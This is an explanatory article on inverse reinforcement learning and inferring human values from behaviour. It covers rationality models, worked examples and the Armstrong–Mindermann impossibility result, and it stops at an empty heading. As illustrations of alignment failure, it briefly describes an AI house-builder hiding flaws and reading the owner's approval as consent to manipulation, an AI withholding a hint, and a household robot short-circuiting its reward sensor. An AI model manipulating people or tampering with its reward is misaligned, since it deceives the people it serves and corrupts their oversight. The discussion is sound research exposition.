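# Inferring human values from behaviour: assumed rationality models and the limits of identification

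## How values are inferred from choices

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists do this when they estimate consumers' preferences from purchases, and machine-learning researchers do it when they want a program to pursue a goal that nobody has managed to write down. Since nobody can observe wants directly, every method needs an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour, usually that people pick better options more often than worse ones. Such an assumption is called a rationality model, a rule that predicts behaviour from a person's values. Some papers call it a "behavioural model" or "human model".

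In machine learning, inferring values from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical score and a program learns by trial and error to maximise it. IRL instead infers the score from observed behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives two typical cases. In one, a marketing analyst has a log of coupon redemptions and wants to predict the response to a new offer. In the other, an engineer watches expert pilots fly a helicopter and wants a program that flies as they do.

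### A drive home in formal terms

A driver who leaves the office every evening can go home by the motorway or by a back road. Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations the driver can be in: at the office, on a clear motorway, in a motorway jam, on the back road, at home. Its *actions* are the things the driver can do in each state, such as choosing one of the two routes at the office. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. In this example, the motorway is clear with probability 0.7 and jammed with probability 0.3, while the back road never varies.

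The *reward function* formally represents a person's values by giving every situation and action a number for how much the person values it. Suppose this driver's rewards are −2 for a clear motorway, −8 for a jam, −3 for the back road and +10 for getting home. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the reward for time on the road (one step away) is multiplied by 0.9, and the reward for getting home (two steps away) by 0.81.

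A *policy* is a full description of what someone does in every state, with probabilities where the behaviour varies. Here it comes down to the choice at the office, and the two simplest policies have these expected values:

- always the back road: 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × 10 = 5.40
- always the motorway: 0.9 × (0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−8)) + 0.81 × 10 = 4.68

A driver with these values who always takes the motorway has a *regret* of 0.72. Regret is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, so Q(office, back road) is 5.40 and Q(office, motorway) is 4.68.

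In IRL, the observer does not see the rewards. The observer has a log of evenings and routes, usually knows the transition probabilities and γ, and has to infer the rewards −2, −8, −3 and +10, or others that would lead to the same choices.

### Why not copy the driver?

An engineer who only wanted a program to drive home as this driver does could skip the reward function and train the program directly on the log to copy the driver's choice in each state. This approach, called imitation learning or behavioural cloning, stops working when circumstances change. If the council closes the back road and opens a toll tunnel, the log has no record of the driver facing that choice. Someone who knows how much the driver minds jams, delay and tolls can still work out which route to suggest. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) state in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function is usually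 the most succinct and transferable description of a task, and that one can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes.

Economists infer preferences for the same reason. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both the economic and the machine-learning methods, describes a study of car taxes in Denmark. Taxes on new cars had long been very high and had varied little, so past data could not directly show what a cut would do. The economists used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

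The other reason is to do better than the person observed. A program that copies a driver with a regret of 0.72 has the same regret. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give both reasons and add that a reward function is easier to interpret than a policy. But improving on someone, unlike copying them, requires a view about which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

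The two purposes set different standards of success. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when IRL is used only for imitation, it hardly matters whether the learned reward function matches the person's true intentions, as long as the resulting behaviour is good. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's (2004) *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard, but it may never recover that standard. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has recovered someone's values. The largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips and a reported 16–24% gain in route quality. This is a strong result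 for recommending routes, but it leaves open whether the fitted parameters reflect what travellers care about.

### The standard rationality models

Most IRL algorithms, according to Skalse and Abate, rest on one of three rationality models.

**Optimal choice.** The person only ever takes actions with the highest value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) = max_b Q(s, b)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and max_b is the maximum over the available actions b. The model is brittle because it allows for no mistakes. If the driver takes the back road on ninety-nine evenings and the motorway on one, only reward functions that make the two routes exactly equal fit the log. We also can't tell from the model how much better one route is than another. If a driver always takes the back road, we can infer only that it is worth at least as much to them as the motorway.

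**Boltzmann rationality.** The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in s. The rationality parameter β expresses how reliably the person chooses better options. At β = 1 the driver takes the back road on 67% of evenings, because the odds are exp(0.72), or about two to one. The share is 97% at β = 5 and half at β = 0. At β = −1 it falls to 33%, because a negative β describes someone who tends to choose worse options. The formula can also be used to infer values from choices. An observer who sees the 67% and assumes β = 1 can take the logarithm of the odds to recover the gap of 0.72.

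*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form of the Boltzmann model from an old axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, adapted to numerical values. Under this version, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. This ratio can be written as ψ(d), where d is the difference. For any three actions, the first-to-second ratio times the second-to-third ratio must equal the first-to-third ratio, so ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). If better actions must also be more likely, only exponential functions satisfy this equation, and β is the only free parameter.

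The axiom fails when options resemble each other. A commuter might take the car half the time and a red bus the other half. If the company then paints half its buses blue, and red and blue buses are counted as separate and equally good options, the axiom implies that the commuter will choose each of the three a third of the time. The car's share falls from a half to a third, although only the colour of some buses has changed. Pitis proposes the axiom as a principle for designing artificial agents, and the derivation is not evidence that people choose this way.

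Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people make no mistakes. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person always takes the action with the highest value Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a passing taste or circumstance that the person knows about and the observer does not. If these hidden terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with scale σ, then the choices look random to the observer and their probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones, with β = 1/σ. On this reading, the driver had a good reason to take the motorway on the evenings that were slips on the first reading.

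**Maximum causal entropy.** The person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping behaviour varied:

expected sum over t of γᵗ × [R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(sₜ))]

R is the reward function, α is a weight, and H is the entropy of the choice probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), which is zero when the person always does the same thing and largest when all actions are equally likely. For a single decision, maximum causal entropy again gives the Boltzmann formula, with α = 1/β. Over several steps the two models differ, because the entropy bonus also applies to future choices. Suppose the motorway, clear or jammed, has three equally good exits, while the back road offers no further choice. The exits leave Q unchanged, so the Boltzmann model at β = 1 still puts the motorway at 33%. Under maximum causal entropy with α = 1, the choice of three exits adds 0.9 × ln 3 ≈ 0.99 to the motorway, raising its value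 to 5.67, against 5.40 for the back road, and the model predicts the worse route on 57% of evenings. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. In the models that economists use, the same term represents the hidden tastes ε.

When there are only two items to choose between, Boltzmann rationality becomes the **Bradley–Terry model**:

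P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the values of the items and the scale of r has absorbed β. Only the difference matters, since adding 5 to both values changes nothing. Developers of language models fit this model to people's comparisons of two AI answers, which makes it the rationality model with the widest practical reach at present.

The ideas are older than machine learning. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on observed choices. This approach became known as revealed preference, and Skalse and Abate treat IRL as its rough counterpart. The psychologist Duncan Luce used the axiom of irrelevant alternatives to model human choice in 1959, and the economists Daniel McFadden and John Rust developed the hidden-taste version for single choices (1973) and sequences of choices (1987), respectively. Ng and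 Russell gave the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed optimal behaviour and found that the observed policy was optimal under many different reward functions. The reward function was therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data could not determine it uniquely under their assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Boltzmann rule to IRL in 2007. They interpreted its parameter as the observer's confidence in the expert, and computed a probability for each reward function instead of a single answer. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues added the entropy principle in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), and later work extended it to causal entropy.

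### Cake and salad

A single repeated choice can show how much inferred values depend on the assumed rationality model. A person eats in the same canteen every day and chooses cake over salad 80% of the time. If salad is worth 0, the unknown is the net value of cake, which is its pleasure now minus its harm to the person later.

The odds of choosing cake are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, or equally under Boltzmann rationality at β = 1, the net value of cake is the log of these odds, ln 4 ≈ +1.39. A different positive β would change the size of this value (at β = 2 it is 0.69) but not its sign.

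Now suppose that the person has a familiar weakness and counts delayed costs at half their true size when the cake is in sight. If the pleasure is worth 4 and the later cost is c, the choice depends on 4 − c/2, which must equal ln 4 to produce the observed 80%. Hence c ≈ 5.23, and the net value of cake, with the cost counted in full, is 4 − 5.23 = −1.23. This person would be better off with salad by their own values. If the person instead tends to choose the worse option, with β = −1, the value of cake is the log-odds with the sign reversed, or −1.39. Hardly anyone would believe that of a person at lunch, but they would doubt it because of what they know about people in general, since the observed 80% is consistent with it.

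The difference matters when somebody acts on the inference. Suppose an assistant orders the person's lunch. If the first calculation is right, the salads were mistakes and the assistant should order cake every day. This gains 0.28 a day over leaving the person to choose, since choosing cake 80% of the time yields an average of only 1.11 rather than 1.39. If the person instead underweights later costs, ordering cake every day has a regret of 1.23 a day.

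Even the first answer depends on how the formula is interpreted. On the economists' reading, with the same formula and the same β, cake is still worth 1.39 on average, but the person was right to want salad on the days they chose it. Letting the person choose is then worth ln(4 + 1) ≈ 1.61 a day, and an assistant that always orders cake loses 0.22 of that. So two observers can agree on every number in the fitted model but disagree about whether to overrule the person.

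Recording more lunches would not resolve the ambiguity, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 80%. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the *planner* is the person's rule for turning a reward function into a policy, including any mistakes and biases, and a *decomposition* is a pair of planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy. Cake at +1.39 with a mildly noisy planner is one decomposition of the 80%, and cake at −1.23 with a short-sighted planner is another. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this ambiguity is general, and that a preference for simple explanations does not remove it.

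The standard models may still be useful. Skalse and Abate call a rationality model *misspecified* when it differs from the process that produced the data, and they expect every model of human behaviour to be misspecified to some degree, except possibly in narrow domains. Misspecification is common in science, and engineers often work well with models they know to be wrong. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough so far in settings where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one point to another, but he doubts that they will be good enough for designing a city or running a company. To outperform people at such tasks, an AI needs an account of their mistakes so that it knows which parts of their behaviour to discard, and so, in his words, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's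 the main affair." The alternative view is that researchers can treat the rationality model like any other component, starting with a crude version and refining it as data and psychology improve. Which view is right depends on whether better data and psychology could ever distinguish the short-sighted cake-eater from the contented one.

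## Three positions on the model of human error

Researchers in this field agree that people make mistakes when they choose, but disagree about how much depends on the model of those mistakes. Some expect that better models of human choice will eventually show whether cake is worth +1.39 or −1.23 to the canteen customer who picks it 80% of the time. Others think that one of these numbers may be right but that no record of the customer's lunches could show which, so the answer depends on which model the researcher chooses. A group of economists and philosophers doubts that there is a right number, because the customer may have no settled preference between cake and salad.

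### A component to refine

The practical case for refinement is that work can begin now. Christiano doubts that refinement will be enough, but he notes that researchers can already build systems that observe what users do, infer what they want and help them get it, and can deal with each difficulty as it appears. Researchers can also gauge safety by checking whether control has fallen behind capability, meaning that AI systems can act effectively in some domain but nobody can yet infer users' goals there well enough to direct them.

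Boltzmann rationality is a convenient starting point because it adapts easily. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list extensions of it to comparisons between options, reward functions that people write down, whole policies and language. Researchers can also add biases that the model leaves out.

Steinhardt and Evans give a simulated example in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Alice has nine days to write a tedious paper and writes it on the last. The observer sees only whether she works or relaxes each day, and has to infer R, the reward she gets from finishing, when the work itself reduces her reward by 1. A fully rational person would either write the paper on the first day, since early submission is slightly better, or never write it. An observer who assumes optimal choice plus random noise therefore becomes confident, after six days of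 waiting, that R is less than 1 and Alice does not care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the model can explain her behaviour over the nine days only as very noisy.

Steinhardt and Evans then allowed for the possibility that Alice is a hyperbolic discounter, someone for whom the weight of effort or a reward falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that anything d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value, that finishing the paper is worth 2.4 to Alice and the effort −1, and that the reward arrives the day after the work. Working today is then worth 2.4/2 − 1 = 0.2, while working tomorrow is worth 2.4/3 − 1/2 = 0.3. Alice therefore waits, and the next morning she faces the same comparison. She works only on the last day, when she can no longer put it off, even though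 she values the finished paper more than twice as much as she minds the effort. In the simulation, the observer who allowed for this kind of discounting never became confident that Alice did not care.

The richer model avoided a confident mistake, as the refinement view would lead us to expect. But Steinhardt and Evans had built the scenario around procrastination, so they knew which bias to include. Nobody has a full list of the biases of real people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of known biases is only as good as current psychology, and that an algorithm that learns biases alongside preferences still needs some limit on the errors it will consider. They propose basing that limit on *resource rationality*, the idea that apparently irrational behaviour often comes from a sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save people from laborious planning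 when time is short. An observer who assumes resource rationality can attribute a failed plan to limited thought and give more weight to decisions that people took time over.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that assuming resource rationality may avoid the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, since it rules out oddities such as a person who systematically pursues what they least want. But where several planners explain the same behaviour equally well, the behaviour cannot show whether this assumption has kept the right one.

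A more ambitious argument is that an AI can start with a poor estimate of someone's goals as long as it knows it is uncertain. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and an AI play a game in which both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The AI learns about it from what the person does. If the person tries to correct the AI or switch it off, that is evidence about the reward function, so an uncertain AI has a reason to allow it. In a toy example, this works even if the person chooses noisily or has a slight bias.

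Larger departures from rationality cause trouble. To interpret the person's actions, the AI assumes that they play the best strategy for their true reward function, and it keeps acting on this assumption even when its own model of the world shows that it is false. Suppose that a person has circular preferences, as people sometimes do among gambles. Offered two options at a time, they pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. Offered all three, they pick A, B and C in the proportions 1:2:3. The AI gives even odds to two hypotheses:

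- B is worth 10 and C is worth 5
- B is worth 5 and C is worth 10

Under both hypotheses A is worth nothing, and showing all three options reduces the payoff by 1. If the person always picked the best option, showing only B and C would yield 10 under either hypothesis, and showing all three would yield 9. So the AI shows B and C. The person picks B, as they always do from that pair, and the AI comes to strongly favour the hypothesis that B is worth more. If it had shown all three, the person would have picked C half the time and B a third of the time, which would have favoured the other hypothesis. The AI could have predicted all of these choices in advance, yet it treats the choice it arranged as new evidence about the person's values.

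The same assumption causes other errors. Suppose someone wants to solve a puzzle but cannot do it without a hint. The AI assumes that they could solve it if they wanted to, so when they give up, it infers that they did not want to, and it withholds the hint if giving one has any downside. In another case, an AI that builds houses can hide the flaws so well that the owner always approves. An ideal player who objected to this manipulation would reject such a house, so the AI interprets each approval as a sign that the owner likes being manipulated.

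A defender of refinement can say that the AI should replace the false assumption with its accurate predictions of what the person will do. In the circular case, though, those predictions are only choice frequencies, which don't determine whether B or C is worth 10. To infer values from them, the AI still has to decide which choices were mistakes.

The refinement view makes testable predictions. Models that fit human choices better should yield values closer to the true ones, and more data should help. Small errors in the model should cause only small errors in the inferred values, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan have proved a bound on these errors under certain conditions.

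### The main part of the problem

In 2015 Christiano set aside the practical obstacles to inferring values and posed what he called the *easy goal inference problem*. Given unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered this wide open, and very hard even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

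Machine-learning researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. Here the table already predicts the person perfectly, so its accuracy can't be improved. An AI that followed the table would only imitate the person, and doing better than the person requires a model of their errors. But two error models that reproduce the table are equally accurate, so researchers can't choose between them by checking their predictions.

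Christiano expects writing the error model by hand to be about as hard as writing a complete model of human behaviour, because people are not rational agents with some noise added. He also thinks it would not help to ask what the human brain optimises, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by a person's values.

Steinhardt and Evans describe how the same problem arises with ordinary data when an observer misreads a person's actions. If we wrongly believe that someone could have done something, we may infer that they badly wanted to avoid it. Or suppose a video shows a pilot hitting back at an attacker by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on the mental process behind it, which the video doesn't show. An algorithm that uses a standard action classifier assumes an answer to this question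 without any way of checking it.

The observer can also misjudge what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed and we assume they knew it was closed, we may infer that they like going for walks. Similarly, if we overlook that someone keeps forgetting their passwords, we may infer that they want to reset them.

*Long-term plans* cause a subtler error. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. The true explanation would be right 100% of the time if every detail were correct, but a few small errors elsewhere could push it below 99%, making it less accurate than the false one. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the true explanation would also predict finer details, such as how a student studies. They answer that researchers have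 expected this before and been wrong. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words predicted the next word better.

Christiano's complete lookup table would largely fix these errors. We could look up what the walker does when told that the café is closed, and whether the bored worker takes a short-cut to the goal. But the table would not settle another of Steinhardt and Evans's cases, in which Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would start again anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking would correctly predict what he does in a wide range of situations, but many people would still doubt it because they know something about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans think that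 this kind of insight is hard to turn into a formal assumption, and that standard IRL algorithms would miss Bob's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

The best reply to Christiano is that people do make these judgements. Friends and doctors often distinguish what an addict values from what the addiction makes them do, so the necessary information must exist somewhere. One possible source, which Steinhardt and Evans mention, is decisions made with more effort. When people think for a long time, consult experts or try the options out first, their choices may be closer to their true values. This is a good reason to think the problem is solvable. But the premise that careful choices reveal values better than hasty ones is what Armstrong calls a normative assumption, which behavioural data cannot supply. The reply therefore supports Christiano's claim that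 the error model is the essential part of the problem.

Christiano concedes that simple error models work in narrow domains, which leaves some room for the refinement view. He allows that IRL in such domains might become a building block for a general solution, perhaps a fairly simple one, though he thinks this would take new ideas. If he is right, IRL should do well on narrow tasks and at matching experts, but have difficulty when a system has to improve on people. Models that predict behaviour equally well should also imply different values, and more data of the same kind should not resolve the difference.

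However, he suspects that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was not well defined than to answer it. Some economists have made a similar argument about their own field.

### No true preference to find

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise a method that closely resembles IRL with an error model. Behavioural economists often treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without the mistakes, and recommend policies that satisfy those preferences. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

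In one experiment that they discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being given the mug first seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. We would infer the lower value if our error model treated the sellers' reluctance to part with the mug as a bias, and the higher value if it treated the choosers as biased.

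Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an *inner rational agent* with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. In their main thought experiment, Joe picks cream cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. He knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be one correct way to weigh these. If his reasons do not settle the choice, he still feels Joe's inclination towards the more prominent item, and he violates no principle of reasoning by following it. We could insist that a rational agent must always have a complete ranking, but then SuperReasoner might have to invent one that Joe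 never had.

The closest parallel to IRL in their article is a proposal by the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about risky health outcomes. The economists fit a model in which the patient exaggerates losses and distorts probabilities. They then remove these distortions and use what remains to choose the treatment. In IRL terms, they estimate a planner and a reward function together and keep only the reward function.

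Infante and colleagues examine this method through a puzzle known as the Allais paradox, in which people face two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million with an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. Let u be the value of the smaller prize, v the value of the larger one, and 0 the value of winning nothing. If people maximise expected value, the first preference means that u > 0.1v + 0.89u, so 0.11u > 0.1v. The second means that 0.1v > 0.11u, which contradicts the first. In the economists' model, people can choose this way because the step from 99% to 100% feels bigger than the step from 10% to 11%, and the economists' correction removes that feeling as an error. But the questions state the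 probabilities, and people would presumably repeat them correctly if asked. Behaving as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities is not evidence that they reasoned badly.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as when households pay more than they need to for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing. They also accept that the doctor may impose a consistent model on the patient's answers as a useful simplification, provided nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

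Hausman's *On the Econ within* (2016) defended purification. ("Econ" is a nickname for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) He argued that we can identify people's aims and flaws without supposing that they contain an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can conclude that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias.

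Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in a reply also titled *‘On the Econ within’*, add detail to Joe's life. He cares about his health, but he also values small pleasures and thinks that people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money to the cafeteria and had to settle for fruit, he might have regretted that too. Hausman's conclusion requires us to side with Joe at the mirror. We could ask Joe which moment best represents his true self, but his answer may also depend on when we ask. There is no obviously unbiased experiment either, since people may pick one option in a direct choice but put a higher price on the other when they price each separately.

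Infante and colleagues conclude that there is no general reason to expect people's preferences to stay the same across contexts. Anyone who assumes that they do therefore has to justify the assumption, but the conclusion does not show that preferences change in any particular case.

Later defenders have tried to keep purification without the inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, relies on structural rationality (whether a person's preferences fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends *informed preferences*, which people can form with accurate information and considered judgement. These preferences need not be perfectly informed or fully consistent. He argues that these conditions do not require an inner agent because they do not mention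 any psychological process.

Fumagalli illustrates this with a criterion from the economists Bernheim and Rangel. Option A is unambiguously better than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available. If choices vary with circumstances that should not matter, the ranking is indeterminate, unless the person demonstrably misunderstood the options. Fumagalli thinks inconsistency is rarely so widespread that nothing can be recovered, and cites experiments in which people were willing to revise circular choices once they noticed them. When framing changes the price people would pay, economists can still give a range, which for the mug would be $3.12 to $7.12, going by the two medians.

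This defence gives up the single number that most IRL methods are designed to infer. A range may be enough to evaluate a policy, but an assistant ordering lunch has to choose a dish. On the strict criterion, the canteen customer who chooses cake on four days out of five has no unambiguous preference between cake and salad, whereas under the Boltzmann model with any positive β, the same choices imply a preference for cake.

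Zhi-Xuan and colleagues bring similar doubts to AI. They criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach, which treats values as preferences and tries to build AI systems that satisfy them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes this as the dominant technical paradigm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from more basic values, such as honesty, health or beauty. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each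 option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade one consideration against another. Christiano reaches a similar limit by a different argument. For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aiming instead for the ideal of a good assistant, with standards that the people affected would negotiate. Such an assistant would not assume that a preference in one context carries over to another. It would leave hard choices to the user, allow the user's values to change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others.

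*Position* (2026), a paper that also rejects preference matching, warns that negotiations among people with harmful values could end up endorsing those values. It proposes a minimum set of properties that AI systems must never violate. Another difficulty is that a good assistant must still learn each user's preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, so it needs a rationality model, although less depends on that model.

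An assistant can also change the preferences it is trying to learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interactions with AI systems. If we judge a system only by how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences, we cannot tell whether it respects their choices or has shaped what they want.

If people often have no true preference, the values that researchers infer from one person should change systematically with the framing and the method of questioning, and better rationality models should not remove the differences. People who see their own conflicting choices should also not reliably resolve them in the same way. The experiments on circular choices that Fumagalli cites are some evidence against this view. Simulations cannot test it, because the programmer gives each simulated person a true reward function.

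## Proof that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Infante and colleagues doubt that people have settled preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that they do, and imagine an observer with far better evidence than any researcher will ever have. In a paper at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, they prove that even this observer cannot tell what a person wants. They also argue, less conclusively, that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem.

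### An observer who can predict everything

The setting is again a Markov decision process, but without the rewards. A planner p takes a reward function R, with values here between −1 and 1, and produces a policy p(R). A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π, and is a decomposition of it, if p(R) = π.

The observer knows the environment and, as with Christiano's lookup table, the person's entire policy, so the observer would learn nothing more by watching. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the setting allows for a person with a memory. If answering a question counts as an action, the policy also includes every answer the person would give.

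Suppose Nora attends two meetings a week, one with her manager and one without. She speaks up when the manager is absent and stays silent when he is present. This is her whole policy, one of four possible, and a reward function for her is a table of four numbers, one for each action in each meeting. Her friends think that she would like to speak in both meetings and that nerves stop her in one. Formally, speaking is worth 1 and silence 0 in both meetings, and her planner picks the action with the higher reward when the manager is absent, and silence when he is present, whatever the rewards. A colleague might think instead that Nora is prudent and does exactly what she wants.

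### Any reward function fits any policy

By Theorem 1 of the paper, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The theorem also establishes that every planner that can produce π does so from some reward function.

The first half is true because one possible planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half is true because a planner can produce π only if some reward function leads it to return π. Armstrong and Mindermann call both proofs trivial.

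The theorem matters because a planner assigns a policy to every possible reward function, but we observe its policy for only one of them and don't know which one. Suppose that each of the four numbers in Nora's table can only be 0 or 1. There are then 16 reward functions, and since a planner assigns one of four policies to each, there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners assign it Nora's actual policy. So an observer who starts out thinking every planner equally likely learns nothing about her values from her behaviour, and each of the 16 reward functions stays as probable as it was before.

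In terms of probability, the chance of seeing a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. This chance has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in IRL. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, does no harm because it does not change which policy is best. Ng and Russell found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, but this ambiguity disappears if we observe optimal behaviour in enough different environments. Watching Nora in more kinds of meeting does not remove the ambiguity about her values, because whatever she does in them, some planner would do the same under any reward function.

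### Regret of at least half the worst case

When an AI doesn't know a person's reward function, a theorem from a related problem rules out any cautious policy that does fairly well under all the possibilities. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies AI systems that receive their rewards through a faulty channel. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. A *corruption function* represents the fault by converting the true reward in each state into the one that the robot observes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any true reward function and any corruption function are possible.

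The proof pairs every possible world with its mirror image:

1. Take a true reward function R and a corruption function. In the mirror world the true reward is 1 − R, and the corruption function first undoes this reversal and then acts as before. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds.
2. It therefore behaves the same way in both, and over t steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t.
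3. In the original world, let M be the best possible total, m the worst, and G the robot's own total. The robot's regret is M − G. In the mirror world the best total is t − m and the robot gets t − G, so its regret is G − m.
4. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. In the world where M − m is largest, M − m is the worst regret that any policy can have.

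Armstrong and Mindermann carry this over to the inference of values, where the planner takes the place of the corruption function. The observer sees a distorted version of the policy that would be best for the person, and any distortion is possible. If π is now the policy that the AI follows, then

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

where Reg(π, R) is the regret of π when R is the true reward function.

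Suppose Nora has an assistant that can post or hold back her comments in each of the two meetings. If speaking is worth 1 and silence 0, an assistant that posts everything has no regret. If silence is worth 1 and speaking 0, its regret is 2 a week. An assistant that posts in only one meeting has a regret of 1 either way. No assistant can guarantee a regret below 1, which is half the largest possible regret.

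This bound covers the worst case, including reward functions that nobody would attribute to Nora. We can infer little from it about the average loss of an AI that starts with sensible beliefs about what people want. Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, since a class that contains every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. The theorem was also not new in its second setting. In a review published by NIPS (2018), a reviewer pointed out that the submitted version of the paper claimed a theorem that Everitt and colleagues had already proved. The reviewer advised less emphasis on it and more on simplicity, where the paper's real contribution lay. Researchers still cite the two results together. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for example, cites both to explain why methods that learn from behaviour alone have to make strong assumptions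 about how rewards turn into behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not help

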